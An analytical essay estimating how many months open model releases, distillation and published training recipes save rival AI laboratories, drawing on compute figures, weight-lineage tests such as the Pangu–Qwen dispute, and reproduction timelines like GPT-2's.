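For a rival that keeps pace with the frontier, a shortcut is to use the frontier's overall rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year from all causes. Dividing this by k gives ln(g) = 3.27, so effective compute at the frontier grew about 26-fold a year, and a threefold gain took 4.0 months. Using the lowest and highest values of k from the Llama families gives 2.9 and 4.8 months. This range is fairly narrow because the method needs only the combined effect of compute and efficiency, not a separate figure for each. It doesn't help with a rival that is running short of chips.

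### Which rate applies to a rival working alone?

Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up is probably faster because a follower knows the capability is possible, can often find out roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A rival trying to match a released model is catching up, so Scher's higher rates seem right to use.

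Estimates of yearly efficiency gains already include help from earlier releases. Scher counts distilled models on purpose, because existing models will keep helping developers train new ones. This suits a question about one release, since the others would still be available without it, but it gives the wrong answer for all open releases together. If open models and published methods supplied half of a 20-fold yearly gain on a log scale, the rival's efficiency would grow only 4.5-fold a year without them. With fixed compute, a threefold gain would then take 8.8 months instead of 4.4.

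Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, which brings their 6-fold figure closer to the progress of a rival that borrows nothing. The match is still rough, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

Efficiency may also improve more slowly for a rival that can't enlarge its training runs, because some innovations help more at larger scales. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such scale-dependent innovations account for most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade, and the others that the researchers tested add up to less than a 10-fold gain. The experiments used very small models, though,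 and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of recent training runs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, apart from the transformer itself and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. At that rate, a rival with frozen compute would need 50 months to triple its effective compute. The 30 per cent excludes better training data, which Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, considers important. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that data accounts for most of the measured progress. Epoch AI's essay calls the argument plausible. Its reasoning is that at 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out less than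 six years earlier and doesn't look that different as an algorithm.

If the gains come mainly from data, the rival's own growth rate depends on where it gets its data. Much modern training data comes from stronger models. A rival without access to such models would have to pay people to write its data, as American companies also do, and its efficiency would probably grow more slowly.

### How much compute does the rival have?

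Chinese laboratories rarely disclose their compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had to reveal some of their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

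To use such figures in the model, the estimator has to convert dollars into FLOP:

FLOP = (spending / price per chip-hour) × peak speed × utilisation × 3,600

Denain and Wu assume that a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that pre-training uses between 15 and 35 per cent of that speed. If Z.ai had put its whole $216 million into pre-training, it could have performed between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of this range is 4.7 times the bottom. At g = 15, the estimated date of the rival's arrival differs by 6.8 months between the two, before accounting for uncertainty about algorithms.

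Estimates of China's total computing power are no more certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share was falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. A separate estimate by the author's colleague, based on the supply of chips, was almost the same, but the author describes the method as involving a lot of "vibes-based guessing". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. China's total is larger, but many companies share it.

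The growth rate of computing power matters more than the level, which cancels out of the conversion formula. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the fivefold growth in the worked example is faster than any Epoch has estimated for OpenAI. About half of that capacity went to answering customers' queries in 2025, and a smaller share did in 2024, so the compute left for research grew more slowly than the total.

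Nobody has published a comparable series for a Chinese laboratory. China's falling share suggests that its compute grows more slowly than everyone else's. Domestic chips won't fill the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But Epoch AI also finds the trade data consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, points out in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Assuming that a Chinese laboratory's compute doubles each year seems a reasonable middle case, but it's a guess.

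### What is a release worth in compute?

The remaining input is m, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects most of the evidence on it. The essay is about laboratories with a tenth of their competitors' compute. (Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.) To see how much of this gap distillation can close, the essay examines smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1. The table gives each model's score in per cent on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

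| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 per cent of its score on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that models without such a teacher needed several times the pre-training compute to match distilled models on GPQA, and "multiple orders of magnitude" more on MATH. If these mean 4-fold and 100-fold, then at g = 15 the release saves the rival 6 months when the capability is answering graduate-level science questions and 20 months when it is solving school competition problems.

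The gains are smaller for broad capability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Distillation was only part of its training process, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But cutting tokens or parameters doesn't necessarily cut compute by the same factor. The author tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. An m between 3 and 6 would save a rival 4.9 to 7.9 months at g = 15, or 7.4 to 12 months if its compute only doubles and efficiency triples each year.

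All these figures count only the compute that went into the smaller model. That is correct here because another company has already trained the teacher, but it would be a flaw in a study of how much compute AI development requires in total.

Published methods also have a value of m. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3's new architecture, training and data recipes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At g = 15, a rival at the predecessor's level would save 4.1 months if it could copy all of these at once. Epoch AI's survey of efficiency research lists 5-fold to 30-fold gains from single techniques applied after pre-training, which would save 7 to 15 months on the tasks they improve.

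Knowing what works also lets a rival skip experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, generating data and models that were never released. If a published recipe had let Z.ai skip everything but the final runs, it could have built the same models with about an eighth of the compute, so m would be about 8, which is an upper limit. Z.ai could already read other laboratories' papers and study their models, and it still used most of its research compute on work other than final runs.

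Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas does much to close the gap, partly because American labs can copy ideas from Chinese ones too. This is a good argument about the gap, but a method that helps both sides equally still saves the rival time.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has argued that distillation matters a great deal. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models in February 2026, then released a policy paper in May, during Trump's trip to China, that presented distillation attacks as a key challenge in the competition between the United States and China. Anthropic sells access to the models that the three laboratories queried and competes with them for customers, so a large m is in its interest. The evidence it has published is mainly a count of exchanges: 13 million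 for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The count measures how much the laboratories took but not how much their models improved.

Lambert estimates that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens together. Olmo 3, which he helped to build, used 20 billion tokens of comparable data in one stage of its training, and he thinks using ten times as much would have been very reasonable. So the exchanges could have meaningfully improved the later stages of MiniMax's and Moonshot's training. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. Overall he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor or that it would produce a measurable gap in time. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and it takes research to work out why. Reinforcement learning, now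 a large part of how models are taught to reason, requires the model's own attempts at a problem and can't use another model's. Lambert isn't neutral, since developers of open models like his also train on the outputs of other companies' models.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar, notes that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers even though it had by far the fewest exchanges. This suggests that distillation may not explain most of China's progress, but the figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models. Kimi K3, a more recent model, raises the same doubt about distillation. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who finds its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone".

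Neither Lambert nor Sokhansanj gives a multiplier for the effect of distillation, and Anthropic's "fraction of the time" isn't one either. At g = 15, the formula gives a saving of 0.8 months if distillation is worth a 1.2-fold gain, and almost eight months if it is worth 6-fold. The smaller saving would be lost in the variation that release schedules cause in the measured lag. A difference as large as the one between the two savings ought to be visible, but the two sides are arguing about different laboratories, kinds of task and years.

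They also compare distillation with different alternatives. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could query another company's model, download an open one, or pay experts to write out solutions. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason without borrowed examples, though less efficiently. The right m is the gain over the best of these substitutes, which is smaller than the gain over no help at all that most distillation experiments measure.

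### The months a training run takes

Under the formula, the rival gains the capability as soon as it has enough effective compute. In practice, the rival must then train the model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months even for a laboratory that knows exactly what to do.

When the release is a method, the rival's training time makes little difference on average, because the rival has to complete a training run with or without the release and the three months cancel out. When the release is the finished model, the rival skips the run. In the DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp example, this raises the saving from 13.3 months to 16.3, minus whatever time the rival needs to start using the weights.

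Laboratories also start large runs at intervals, so the actual saving is a whole number of intervals. Suppose a rival starts a run every six months and the formula gives a saving of 4.9 months for a published method. There's an 81 per cent chance that the method brings the successful run forward by six months and a 19 per cent chance that it saves nothing. The average saving is still 4.9 months.

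### Checking the model against the measured lag

The same arithmetic predicts how far behind a rival with less compute should be, and we can compare that prediction with the measured lag. If two developers are equally efficient and the leader has ten times the compute, the rival's lag should equal the time the leader took to grow its effective compute tenfold. The table also includes a hundredfold gap because eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American compute advantage at 10 to 100 times.

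| Yearly growth of the leader's effective compute | Predicted lag, tenfold gap | Predicted lag, hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 10.2 months | 20.4 months |
| 30-fold | 8.1 months | 16.2 months |
| 50-fold | 7.1 months | 14.1 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months. With a tenfold compute gap and 15-fold growth a year in effective compute, Chinese developers are about three months closer than their compute alone would put them, which is equivalent to doubling their effective compute. With 50-fold growth, which combines a fivefold rise in compute with the 10-fold efficiency gain that Epoch AI's essay favours, the tenfold gap accounts for the whole lag, leaving nothing for releases or distillation to explain. With a hundredfold gap and 15-fold growth, Chinese developers are more than a year closer than their compute alone would put them,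 which is equivalent to a 21-fold gain in effective compute.

Like the lag, the unexplained part mixes the effect of open releases with everything else that helped the rival. It also includes errors in the compute figures, such as a failure to count rented and smuggled chips. Compute data can't separate these, so evidence of what the rival borrowed has to come from its models and from what it has published about how it built them.

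## What do shared weights, architecture and code reveal about borrowing?

A rival that builds on a released model usually leaves evidence in the model it publishes. The new model's weights resemble the original's, or its configuration file describes the same design. This evidence shows that the rival used the release, but to estimate the months saved, an analyst also needs to know how long the rival would have taken without it.

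A rival often doesn't say which model it built on. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name the model that theirs came from, but the site neither requires this nor checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a survey by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that over 60 per cent of the models there don't document a parent model. Some of those were trained from scratch and have none, but an analyst who relies on the labels will still miss a lot of borrowing.

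### What a rival can borrow

A rival can take a model's weights, its architecture, its tokenizer, the code that trained it, or its outputs. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The tokenizer splits text into the fragments that the model processes.

| What the rival borrows | Trace it leaves | Work the rival can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numerical similarity that survives most later training | Pre-training, and the data collection and experiments behind it |
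| Architecture | The same layer counts, sizes and sometimes names | Design experiments, and writing software to run the model |
| Tokenizer | The same vocabulary file | Building a vocabulary, usually a small job |
| Training code | Nothing in the weights; perhaps licence notices or shared bugs in published code | Writing and debugging training software |
| Outputs, used as training data | No shared weights; perhaps similar answers | Writing or buying examples |

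Weights save a rival the most time because the training run is already finished. A rival that takes them also takes the architecture and normally the tokenizer, since the weights don't work without them. A rival that takes only the architecture still has to do its own pre-training. Matching architectures are weak evidence that one developer copied another, because both may have followed the same published papers.

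### Testing for shared weights

Training a model from scratch starts from random weights. Two developers who start from different random weights end up with different final weights, even if they use the same design and data. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on new examples) starts from that model's weights and changes them fairly little.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. The p-value is the probability that the models would be at least as similar as they are if that hypothesis were true.

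To estimate how much similarity arises by chance, the test uses the fact that a layer's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes, have no natural order. Swapping two units and rewiring their connections to match gives a model that behaves identically. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so every order is equally likely, but a descendant inherits its parent's order. The test shuffles the first model's units many times and compares each shuffled copy with the second model. If the original resembles the second model more than 999 shuffled copies do, the p-value is about one in a thousand. A quicker version matches each unit in one model to its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the matched units come in the same order.

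The test detects that one model descends from another even after much further training. It linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 despite 750 billion tokens of additional training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

A rival can defeat this version by shuffling its model's hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which first matches the two models' units by how they respond. It works across different architectures and still detects descent when someone has retrained whole layers from scratch. Its output is not an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models.

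Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, a tool from 2026, estimates the probability that a model descends from one of 37 reference models. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares this sample with the reference models in four ways. It gives no verdict when the estimate is between 50 and 90 per cent, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection.

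Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compare models using what they call spectral fingerprints. They square the entries of each weight matrix, add the squares and take the square root. This gives one number per layer, and the numbers from first layer to last form a curve. They treat two models as similar if their curves rise and fall together.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrix that carries information into a block of the network by the one that carries it out, which gives a square matrix M. In trained models of this type, M has a large component along its diagonal, whoever trained it. The researchers subtract that component and compare what remains:

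R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix. The test can still detect descent after someone shuffles the hidden units, because multiplying the two matrices cancels the shuffle.

| Test | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | 210 pairs among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, 69 of them related | Detected all 69 |
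| modelDNA | 13 related pairs, 107 unrelated | No errors |
| Spectral fingerprints | 20 pairs with a common base, 10 from the same series, 27 unrelated | Separated the 20 from the rest |
| Centered residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | 52 pairs of small networks, 45 pairs of small language models | No errors |

These clean results come from small test sets. modelDNA raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs and missed none of 13 related pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent and its true miss rate about 20 per cent. At either rate, the corresponding test would come out clean about one time in twenty. Bin Adil and Aamir also left some hard cases out of the scored set. One is SOLAR-10.7B, a 32-layer model that its developer enlarged to 48 layers, for which modelDNA reports no match.

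Chen and colleagues claim over 110 pairs, but they count each of their 57 real pairs twice, the second time with faint random noise added. They also say that their score separates models of different sizes in the same series from models by different developers, but their results don't fully support this. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, from different companies, score 0.62, while two sizes of Llama 2 score 0.45. Adding the noise alone cut the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. Still, models with a common base score close to 1 and no unrelated pair comes close to that, so the method seems sound for detecting direct descent.

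Thakur and Khoury's small language models had about 30 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 90,000 times as many. They also checked Llama 2 7B against ten public models. Two lightly fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. With only seven unrelated models, though, the lowest p-value the method can give is one in eight.

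All the weight tests need both models' weights, so they don't work on a rival that keeps its model on private servers. A match also doesn't show which model came first.

### Distilled models look unrelated

Weight tests miss distillation. If the rival's new model starts from its own random weights, it copies no weights from the model it learns from. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to all weight-based methods.

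Thakur and Khoury found, using small language models, that comparing weights detects copying but not distillation. The lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70 per cent of its weights deleted. Distilled students averaged 0.002 and independently trained models 0.003. The students had learned something from their teachers, since they agreed with the teacher's first choice of next token 1.4 percentage points more often, but their weights didn't show it. Not detecting distillation is a strength when checking who copied a file, but it's a serious gap when estimating months saved, since distillation is one of the main ways a rival might use a release.

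Comparing models' outputs can supply some of the missing evidence. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, most of them unfinished statements such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". They recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens and measured how much the lists overlapped. The method works across architectures. It still works fairly well with only the top five tokens, so it could cover some models whose weights are private.

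The scores don't distinguish one kind of borrowing from another. Fine-tuned models overlapped with their bases by 0.39 on average, and pairs with no documented relationship by 0.22. But models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, and GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained independently on overlapping web text, scored 0.40. Wu and colleagues point out that no score based only on outputs can solve this problem. If inheriting weights and sharing training data can produce the same outputs, the outputs can't show which occurred.

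Each model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has a parent, the Qwen or Llama model whose weights it inherited, and a teacher, R1. TokenPrint ranked the true parent first or second among 33 candidates for all five models, but first for only one.

Finding the teacher is harder. Wu and colleagues measured how often each of 13 models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. The Llama-based student agreed with it on 79 per cent of prompts, compared with 69 per cent for the Llama model it started from, so distillation seems to have made it more like the teacher. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which isn't one of the R1 students, agreed on 86 per cent. As a group, the students didn't differ significantly from the other models (p = 0.13). The ten-point shift is informative only because the researchers could compare the student with the model it started from, which an investigator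 who suspects a rival of distillation usually can't do.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute shows what can go wrong when someone applies a lineage score without a good comparison group. On 30 June, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B through further training.

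HonestAGI based its evidence on attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another, which uses four weight matrices in each layer. It calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, a measure of how widely they are spread, and listed the results from the first layer to the last. It then correlated the lists for different models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927.

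According to The Decoder, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, saying it had developed the model in-house and had not continued training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. Both statements can be true, since a developer can train its own weights with someone else's code. The GitHub post later disappeared, but an archived copy survives. South China Morning Post, which is owned by Qwen's developer, Alibaba, also covered the dispute in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

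Whether 0.927 is high depends on how unrelated models score. Bin Adil and Aamir, relying on HonestAGI's paper, give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which would make 0.927 remarkable. But Chen and colleagues ran the same statistic on their 27 unrelated pairs, as a baseline for their own method, and got much higher scores. The median is 0.77, and 15 of the 27 pairs exceed 0.7. Five pairs score 0.927 or more:

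| Unrelated pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.952 |
| Yi-6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.928 |

About one unrelated pair in five scores as high as Pangu and Qwen. The low scores come mostly from pairs that include Gemma or Falcon, whose designs are further from Llama's. The 14 pairs that include neither model all score above 0.74, and five of them reach 0.927.

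Even if every true descendant scored at least 0.927, a score that high would multiply the odds of descent by only 27/5, or 5.4. If the comparison is limited to the 14 more similar pairs, it would multiply them by 2.8. Someone who had put the chance that Huawei used Qwen at 10 per cent should therefore raise it to between 24 and 38 per cent. These figures are rough because the 27 pairs come from only eight models, none of which is a mixture-of-experts model like Pangu, which sends each token to only some of its parts.

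HonestAGI's sample also contained 13 models besides Pangu. If each had a 5 in 27 chance of matching Pangu that well by accident, at least one would do so 93 per cent of the time. The real chance is lower, because nine of the 13 are Qwen models and their scores are probably correlated. But if HonestAGI chose Qwen2.5-14B because it matched Pangu best, its correlation with Pangu is weaker evidence than it looks.

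None of this clears Huawei. Ordinary fine-tunes score close to 1 on HonestAGI's statistic, but heavy further training might well lower the score to 0.927. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive test, which compares the weight matrices themselves and corrects for attempts to disguise them. When Chen and colleagues ran that test, none of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.0084. Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, scored 0.67, which suggests that Mistral reused weights from one model in the other. HonestAGI accused Huawei of roughly the same kind of reuse, and anyone with enough storage can run the test on Pangu and Qwen.

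### 01.AI's Yi and Meta's Llama

The dispute over the Yi models was about their architecture. In November 2023, 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had founded less than a year earlier, released the language models Yi-6B and Yi-34B. A developer on Hugging Face pointed out that Yi used Llama's architecture but gave different names to two of its tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights). 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored Llama's names, but maintained that it had trained the weights itself.

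Later weight tests support 01.AI's account. Thakur and Khoury found that Yi-6B has the same number of layers and dimensions as Llama 2 7B, but their lineage score for the pair was 0.00002, in line with unrelated models. The evidence is limited to the smaller Yi model, and it compares that model with Llama 2, not with the first Llama, which Meta had released in February 2023.

Three other Chinese models in the same comparison, InternLM-7B and two from Baichuan, also have the same dimensions and score close to zero. Stanford HAI reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, which can mean two things. A laboratory can fine-tune Meta's weights, which lets it skip pre-training, or it can train a new model with Llama's architecture, as 01.AI says it did, which leaves it with almost all the cost of pre-training.

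Borrowing the design still had advantages. Software that already worked with Llama could run Yi with little or no change, provided the names matched, which is why developers cared about the names of two tensors. Meta had also shown that the design trained well at a large scale, so 01.AI didn't have to find that out. But most of the design's components came from earlier published research, and other open designs were available. Without Llama, 01.AI would probably have followed one of those, which might have delayed it by weeks, though nobody has measured this.

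### From borrowed steps to months

To convert lineage into time, an analyst can list the steps that the rival skipped, give each a duration and subtract the time that the best substitute would have taken. Suppose a rival fine-tunes a released model instead of training its own base model. The durations below are invented, except that Epoch AI also assumes about three months for the training run:

- Collecting and cleaning data takes 3 months.
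- Writing and debugging the training software takes 2 months.
- Experiments to settle the design and recipe take 2 months, and need the software.
- The pre-training run takes 3 months, and needs everything else.

These steps add up to ten months, but the rival could have collected data while it wrote software and ran experiments. The software and experiments take a total of four months, so the run would have started after four months and finished after seven. If adapting the released model takes one month, the release saves six months, provided the rival had no other options. The next table adds other options.

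| Best substitute for the release | Months needed without the release | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 |
| Public training software and recipe | 6 | 5 |
| Weaker open model that needs an extra month of training | 2 | 1 |
| Equally good open model | 1 | 0 |

Public software and a recipe spare the rival four months of work but shorten the project by only one, because the rival still has to wait for data collection. If another open model is nearly as good, most of the saving disappears. The rival used the release in all four cases, so its weights would be the same and a lineage test would return the same tiny p-value. The test can therefore prove that the rival used the model, but not that it needed it.

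The durations are just as uncertain. If each step could take half or twice as long, the seven months could be anything from three and a half to fourteen. An analyst can't narrow that range by studying the finished model, because its weights contain no record of how long a team spent cleaning data or how many runs failed. That would take other evidence, such as the rival's dated internal records or the time a similar laboratory took to do the same work without the release.

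Even if HonestAGI was right that Huawei built Pangu from Qwen2.5's weights, we can't tell from the weights how much time this saved. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, nine months before Huawei's model appeared, and Llama 3.1 was already available. If Huawei could have started from Llama instead, Qwen saved it little time, even though the rest of its work depended on Qwen's weights. If only Qwen handled Chinese well enough, it may have saved Huawei months.

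A more detailed lineage score doesn't help estimate the time saved either. Chen and colleagues' second measure tracks how far later training has turned a model's weights away from those of its base. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.976 against its base after training on a tenth of Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, and 0.889 after training on all of it. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-4B scores 0.208. The measure gives some idea of how much the borrower changed, but a large automated run can move weights a long way in days, while months of careful data work may move them only a little. modelDNA can show that a merged model called NeuralPipe is about 64 per cent one parent and 36 per cent the other, but those are proportions in an average of two sets of weights and don't measure how much time either parent saved.

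Lineage tests can also miss borrowing, because copied ideas leave no trace in weights. A rival can read a technical report, adopt its data mixture and training schedule, and train from its own random initial weights. Every weight test will then classify the model as independent, however much work the report saved. If Moonshot's estimate for Kimi K3's recipe is right, a rival that copied the whole recipe could save about four months without sharing any weights with Kimi. Another rival could fine-tune Kimi's weights and save no time because an equally good model was available. Ranking the two by lineage would wrongly suggest that the second rival saved more time.

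Published ideas do leave dated evidence elsewhere, in the papers that cite them and in other teams' attempts to reproduce the results.

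## What do the dates of citations and reproductions show?

When a developer announces a result, other teams often try to build a system that matches it. The time they take shows how long a capable team needs when it has only what the developer published. For a model whose weights stayed private, as GPT-5's did, that time also estimates how many months publishing the weights would have saved a rival.

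To estimate how much time a paper or training recipe saved rivals, an analyst compares how long they typically took to match results that developers explained in full with how long they took to match results whose methods developers kept private. The difference between the two times estimates the months saved by publication. Both groups will include recent results that nobody has matched yet, and leaving them out distorts the estimate.

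### Results that nobody has matched yet

Survival analysis comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. If a patient has lived 14 months so far, researchers know only that the survival time is at least 14 months. Dropping such patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, just as dropping results that have not yet been matched makes reproduction look faster than it is.

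The waits below are invented. A plus sign marks a result that rivals had still not matched when the count stopped.

| Group | Months until a rival matched each result |
|---|---|
| Six open results | 2, 3, 4+, 5, 6, 9+ |
| Six closed results | 3+, 4, 7, 8+, 10, 14+ |

The standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the chance S(t) that a result is still unmatched after t months. For each month in which rivals match something, the analyst counts the matches, d, and the results that were unmatched and under observation until then, n. Multiplying the fractions that remain gives

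S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

For the closed results, the calculation goes like this:

| Month | Results still unmatched and under observation | Matches | Fraction remaining | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.30 |

The result marked 3+ leaves the calculation after month 3, so only five remain at month 4. S(t) first drops below one half in month 10, so the median wait for closed results is 10 months. The same calculation gives a median of 5 months for open results, so publication appears to have saved 5 months.

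Other methods give different estimates of the saving from the same twelve numbers. Averaging only the matched results gives 4 months for the open group and 7 for the closed group, a saving of 3 months. If waiting times are exponential, as Commey assumes, the average wait is the total months of observation divided by the number of matches. That is 29/4 = 7.3 months for open results and 46/3 = 15.3 for closed ones, a saving of 8 months.

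Twelve results are also far too few to show whether publication sped rivals up. Under the exponential assumption, rivals matched open results 2.1 times as fast as closed ones, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.5 to 9.4 times, so publication could have slowed rivals down. If the observed difference were twofold, each group would need about 16 matches for the range to exclude no effect.

All of these methods assume that unmatched results resemble matched ones. This assumption fails when rivals stop trying, for instance because a better model has made the old target pointless. The long wait then reflects their loss of interest rather than the difficulty of the work.

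### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but, fearing misuse, published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a staged release. In the meantime anyone could read the paper and download the smaller models with their tokenizer. OpenAI withheld the largest model's weights, the training code and most details of how it had cleaned the training data.

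Other teams reproduced the large model anyway. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this kind of model, spent about 200 hours on it, mostly in April and May. He writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that a Google research programme lent him the chips and that training took about a week. He had to guess several settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly the model adjusts at each stage of training. His post links to samples of the model's writing but gives no test scores, so it shows when he made the attempt but not whether the copy was as good as the original. He planned to publish the weights in July but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

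In August, two master's students at Brown University published a model of the same size. Neither had any experience with language models, according to *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, and the computing time was worth about $50,000. Their model predicted test texts about as well as OpenAI's on most data sets. A public model of this size was therefore available six months after the announcement, almost three months before OpenAI published its own.

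In those six months, the students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its training settings. They also used the tokenizer that OpenAI had published with its small models. Reproducing GPT-2 from its paper alone would probably have taken them longer.

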